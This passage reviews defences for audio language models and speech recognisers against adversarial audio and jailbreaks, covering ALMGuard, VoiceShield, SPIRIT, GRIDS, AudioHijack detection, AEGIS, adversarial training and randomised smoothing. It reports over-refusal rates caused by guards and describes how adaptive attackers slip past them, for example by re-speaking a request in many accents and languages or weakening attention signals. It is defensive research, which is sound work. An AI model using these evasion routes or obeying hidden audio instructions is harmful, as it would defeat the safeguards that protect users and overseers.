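Besides compressing the audio, a developer can protect a model by adding something to the sound, changing the network's activations, monitoring them for signs of an attack, or training the network differently. All of these can harm ordinary use, for example by causing more transcription errors or more refusals of harmless requests.

Researchers often test a defence only with recordings made to attack the unprotected model. A defence that stops nearly all of these may stop few recordings made by an attacker who adapts to it. Luo and colleagues describe attack research as mature and defences as underdeveloped.

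### A perturbation that makes the model refuse

Defenders can also use universal perturbations. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed a fixed pattern that the defender adds to the log-mel spectrogram of every recording. They searched for the pattern that makes a model most likely to answer jailbreak recordings with one particular refusal sentence.

A pattern spread over all frequency bands also damaged ordinary speech, raising Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 26.9%. Jin and colleagues therefore gave each band *f* a score:

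*s*(*f*) = *g*ₛ(*f*) / (*g*ₐ(*f*) + a small constant)

Here *g*ₛ is the average size of the gradient for the refusal, and *g*ₐ is the same quantity for Whisper's transcription of the speech. A high score means small changes in the band strongly affect refusals but barely affect transcription. For three of the four models, only the 48 highest-scoring of 128 bands were altered.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four models. For comparison, it includes random noise added to the recording and a text prompt with two examples of refusals.

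| Attack | No defence | Random noise | Examples of refusals | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed sound after the request | 53.5 | 15.0 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
| Designed sound over the request | 68.5 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 |
| Designed sound before the request | 29.3 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |
| Request repeatedly reworded by a language model | 39.1 | 35.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Persuasive wording | 41.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 36.0 |
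| Text examples of harmful answers | 18.3 | 21.2 | 2.3 | 10.9 |

ALMGuard works best against designed sounds. Against attacks that rely on wording, two written examples of refusals worked better. ALMGuard lowered the average success rate across all six attacks from 41.6% to 14.6%. The 4.6% average that the paper's abstract gives for advanced audio attacks covers only the attack in the first row.

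On ordinary speech, ALMGuard raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 8.7%, compared with 12.1% for random noise. The average quality of the model's replies fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a ten-point scale. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell further, from 7.26 to 6.02, because Jin and colleagues had to alter all 128 bands to protect it against reworded requests.

Jin and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on LLaMA-Omni, adding the defensive pattern at every step of the attacker's search. The attack succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% when the attacker ignored ALMGuard. Against the adaptive attack, ALMGuard lowered the undefended rate by only 11.9%, to 66% or 69%, depending on whether the figure means percentage points or a proportion. ALMGuard still did better than the five other defences, which all left the rate above 70%, but it is hard to agree with Jin and colleagues that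 this is strong robustness.

Even if a company kept its pattern secret, an attacker with a copy of the model could probably compute a similar one, because the highest-scoring bands were similar in all four models.

The paper also bounds how much worse the defence can do on new attacks than on the *n* examples used to build it. With probability 1 − *α*, the average loss is at most √(ln(2/*α*)/(2*n*)) higher. This holds only if the pattern was chosen without looking at those examples and future attacks resemble them. ALMGuard's search used the examples, and an adaptive attacker has an incentive to produce attacks unlike them.

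### Guards that also block harmless requests

Another option is to screen the recording before the model answers. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both VoiceShield, which is a separate classifier built on Whisper, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful. They used ten open models, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests.

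| Defence | Average attack success, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 17.1 |
| VoiceShield | 16.5 | 30.7 |
| Written instruction | 6.4 | 46.1 |

The instruction stopped most attacks, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Refusals may be rarer in everyday use, since these requests came from a safety benchmark.

VoiceShield cut the success rate of openly spoken jailbreak prompts from 17.6% to 0.4%. It did almost nothing against an attack that repeats the same request in different languages, accents, emotions and speaking rates until one version works. That attack's success rate fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. The attack uses no gradients. It adapts to the defence in a simple way, by trying many versions on the protected model, and this was enough to get past the classifier.

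### Replacing the activations that react most

The defence in *SPIRIT* replaces the activations, or outputs, of the neurons that react most to a perturbation *δ*. For each neuron, the researchers averaged the change in its activation *A* over the *L* positions of a recording:

Δ*A* = (1/*L*) Σₙ |*A*(*x*ₙ + *δ*ₙ) − *A*(*x*ₙ)|

The replacement values came from a recording without the perturbation. A real defender does not have that recording, so the practical version of the defence uses a denoised copy of the suspicious recording.

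The researchers tried this separately in Qwen2-Audio's encoder and in its language model. Word error rates are for clean read speech, and usefulness is an automatic score from 1 to 10.

| Version | Attacks stopped, % | Usefulness | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Denoised recording alone | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Encoder, 10% of activations | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
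| Encoder, 20% of activations | 99.9 | 6.33 | 2.86 |
| Language model, 5% of activations | 96.3 | 6.80 | 3.15 |
| Language model, 20% of activations | 99.1 | 6.83 | 3.66 |

The encoder version stopped slightly more attacks and did less harm to transcription. The language model version kept the answers as useful as they were without a defence. This may be because the language model still receives the full encoder output and loses detail only in the selected neurons, whereas a change in the encoder affects everything that follows.

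The columns describe slightly different defences, though. The researchers took replacement activations from the original clean recording when measuring how many attacks the defence stopped, but from denoised audio when measuring usefulness and word error rate. Nobody has therefore shown that the practical version, which uses denoised audio, stops 99% of attacks. It probably stops many of the attacks in this test, since denoising alone stopped 99.2%. The main benefit of replacing activations is that it preserves more of the model's usefulness than denoising does.

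The score for stopping attacks is also easy to inflate. Adding a constant to 0.1% of the encoder's activations apparently stopped every attack, but it also raised the word error rate on ordinary speech to 86%. The researchers' scoring program checked for phrases typical of compliance, so it counted garbled answers as safe.

The researchers argue that the defence withstands a highly capable attacker because the attacker could calculate gradients through the model. But the attacks were generated using the undefended model. An attacker who calculated gradients with the defence running could have searched for a perturbation that survives denoising. The defence also triples the computing needed for each answer.

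### Unusual neighbourhoods in the encoder

A defender can check whether a representation looks abnormal instead of repairing it. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GRIDS. The method estimates local intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of independent directions that the vectors around a given vector spread into.

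On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times as many. The faster the number grows, the higher the dimension. GRIDS estimates it from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between a vector and its *k* nearest neighbours:

dimension = −1 / [average of log(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ) for *i* from 1 to *k* − 1]

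The estimate is 1.4 if the nearer neighbours are all half as far away as the *k*th, and 9.5 if they are all 90% as far away. Ordinary speech tends to occupy relatively few directions, and a perturbation can push vectors in other directions.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues added white noise, babble, a second speaker or designed noise to 918 short recordings. They calculated the average dimension at each of the 12 layers of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, then trained a simple classifier on these 12 numbers to separate designed noise from the rest.

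The reported area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, depending on the model, the attack and the noise level.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The table shows results for WavLM under noise designed to disrupt the transcript, with the detector set to catch 95% of attacks. An attack counted as successful if the word error rate rose by at least 20 percentage points and reached at least 30%.

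| Signal-to-noise ratio, decibels | AUC | Attack success, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 80 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 28 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 4 | 43 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 1 | 60 |

The perturbations that were hardest to detect mostly did no harm, but this may be because the search was weak. Designed noise at 40 decibels raised WavLM's word error rate by only 3 points here, far less than noise at that level did to the SpeechBrain recogniser. A better search might find perturbations that are both harmful and hard to detect.

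The results for wav2vec 2.0 contradict each other. At 20 decibels, one table shows the transcript attack raising the word error rate by 5 points on average, and another shows it succeeding on 78% of recordings. Success means a rise of at least 20 points, so the average should have risen by more than 15. The labels of the two attacks are probably swapped in one table. If so, the reported finding that the attack easier to detect on WavLM is harder to detect on wav2vec 2.0 may come from that error.

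The test conditions also made detection somewhat easier. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of attack and noise level, but a defender wouldn't know either in advance. All the attacks were designed only to cause errors, not to evade the detector.

### Detecting a hidden instruction

Chen and colleagues tried several ways to detect AudioHijack, their attack that hides instructions in a recording's echoes. One method compares the model's predictions before and after distorting the sound, because distortion often disrupts adversarial perturbations. Reduced sample precision, resampling, filtering and a form of speech coding all gave an AUC below 0.6, little better than guessing. The distortions probably left the echo-like perturbation largely intact, and the predictions were too unstable to be a reliable signal.

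Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of ordinary recordings.

A defence that asks the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings. It missed nearly all attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, because such answers don't look malicious. Warning the model in advance, with examples of hidden instructions, lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most attack goals.

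The most successful detector used the language model's attention. For every attention head in every layer, Chen and colleagues measured how much the answer drew on the recording and subtracted how much it drew on the user's request. AudioHijack works partly by pulling attention towards the recording, and a linear classifier could recognise the resulting pattern. The classifier had a precision of 0.98 (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of attacks it caught).

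They then tested an attacker who knew about this detector and pulled less strongly on the model's attention. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate dropped by at most 10 percentage points. The attacker lost little because the attention term had added only 1 to 14 points to attacks computed for many different requests. An attacker who searched directly for an attention pattern like that of an ordinary recording, rather than only reducing the signal, might evade detection more often.

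Even without an adaptive attacker, the detector would be difficult to use in a large service. If the test had equal numbers of ordinary and altered recordings, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 mean that about 1.9% of ordinary recordings set off an alarm. At that rate, if one recording in 1,000 contains an attack, the detector raises about 20 false alarms for every attack it catches, or about 110 against the adaptive attacker. An alarm could still be useful if it only made the assistant ask for confirmation before sending an email.

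### Recognising a risk without refusing

For jailbreaks, the main failure may come after the encoder. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined audio language models layer by layer and found that when a jailbreak succeeded, classifiers could still detect signs of a harmful request in the middle layers, but the later layers didn't turn these signs into a refusal.

AEGIS places a detector at a middle layer. When the detector finds a risk, it switches on small additional networks in later layers that make a refusal more likely. Across six models and three collections of audio jailbreaks, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly. Most ordinary requests should pass unchanged because the additional networks run only when the detector finds a risk.

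These rates come from existing collections of jailbreaks, not from attacks designed around AEGIS. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep its score low while still getting a harmful answer. The method also depends on the request looking harmful, so it would probably not block a hidden command such as "unlock the door".

### Training against the worst perturbation

All these defences leave the original network's weights unchanged. Adversarial training changes them by trying to solve a minimax problem:

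min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)]

Here *f* is the network, *θ* its weights, *x* a recording and *y* the correct answer. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget *ε* that does the most harm, and in the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this harm low on average.

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current network, adjusts its weights to reduce the error on the attacked recordings, and repeats both steps with the updated network.

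Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it has to search for an attack on each training example. A 50-step search adds about 50 forward and backward passes through the network per example. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, note that strong attacks take much longer to compute for speech recognisers than for classifiers. An earlier attempt at adversarial training for speech used single-step attacks, which need less computation but give much weaker protection.

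Little published work applies these defences to audio language models. The survey by Feng and colleagues lists one study of adversarial training, by Alexos and others in 2025. They used synthesised harmful requests to train a model that joined a conformer encoder to the language model FLAN-T5, which made it safer than standard safety training did. The survey lists no work on randomised smoothing, the other main approach with a record of withstanding strong attacks.

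Ordinary safety training doesn't replace defences at the encoder. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) describes a method for teaching audio language models to refuse plainly harmful questions without refusing too many harmless ones. Its limitations section lists jailbreaks and adversarial audio as possible remaining risks.

A developer could also apply the minimax idea to the encoder alone, training it to keep its vectors for a perturbed recording close to those for the original. This might benefit every language model connected to that encoder. StableToken's training has a similar aim but uses only random noise. The developer would have to check the encoder for excessive invariance.

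Adversarial training gives no guarantee either, because the inner search may miss the worst perturbation.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee by making the input deliberately noisy. The defender adds fresh random noise to a recording many times, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. For a classifier *f*, the smoothed answer is

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest probability that *f*(*x* + *η*) = *c*

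where *η* is Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* in each sample. If the attacker's perturbation is small compared with this noise, the noisy copies of the original and altered recordings look statistically almost the same. The vote is therefore likely to give the same result.

Voting is harder when the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no sentence won a majority. They voted on each word instead. If three copies give "turn off the light", "turn of the light" and "turn off a light", the whole sentences tie, but word-by-word voting gives "turn off the light".

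The model also has to recognise very noisy speech. With *σ* = 0.02, where the noise is about 7 to 11 decibels below the speech in most recordings, the word error rate of the recogniser DeepSpeech2 rose from 9.7% to 63%. Brief retraining on noisy speech reduced it to 16%, and voting over 16 copies reduced it further to 12%. Together, these steps recovered most of the accuracy DeepSpeech2 had lost on clean audio, but each recording still needed 16 runs.

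Olivier and Raj tested adaptive attackers, which averaged gradients over 16 noisy runs and replaced any step that blocked the gradient with a smooth substitute. The table shows how loud a perturbation had to be to make DeepSpeech2 output a sentence chosen by the attacker.

| Defence | Word error rate without attack, % | Signal-to-noise ratio of the attack, decibels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 27 |
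| MP3 compression | 9 | 16 |
| Smoothing, *σ* = 0.01 | 11 | 14 |
| Smoothing, *σ* = 0.02 | 14 | 8 |
| Smoothing, *σ* = 0.02, without retraining | 31 | 5 |

These figures cover 100 recordings, so the error rates differ slightly from those on the full test set. With the stronger smoothing noise and retraining, the perturbation needed nearly nine times the amplitude that worked on the undefended model. At 8 decibels, people would easily hear it, but the attacker could still get the chosen sentence almost word for word.

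The guarantee itself works as follows. Suppose that at least a share *p* of noisy runs, with *p* above one half, give a transcript whose word error rate against some sentence is below a chosen limit. Then more than half of the runs will stay below that limit for any perturbation whose total size ‖*δ*‖ is less than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It grows as the model becomes more consistent under noise. The guarantee covers the share of individual runs that stay close to the sentence, not the final transcript after voting.

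The protected range is very small for speech. With *σ* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.047. This limit applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each sample by only about 0.00012 within the limit. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.06, the guarantee covers perturbations at least 54 decibels quieter than the speech. The targeted attacks on the undefended recogniser were only 27 decibels quieter than the speech, so the guarantee would not cover them.

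Proving that *p* is high enough also takes many runs. Even if every run stayed within the limit, the defender would need about 300 runs to be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.99. Olivier and Raj say that useful guarantees require thousands of runs, and they leave the practical problem open for large recognisers. Their evidence of robustness therefore comes from the attacks they tried, not from the guarantee.

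Smoothing would be harder still to apply to an audio language model. Every run would pass through a language model with billions of parameters, and two correct answers to a question may share hardly any words, so word-by-word voting wouldn't work. Voting would be easier if the model only had to choose between a few actions, such as locking a door, unlocking it or doing nothing. Several defences for audio language models add random noise, but adding it once, without a vote, gives no guarantee and still makes the speech harder to recognise.
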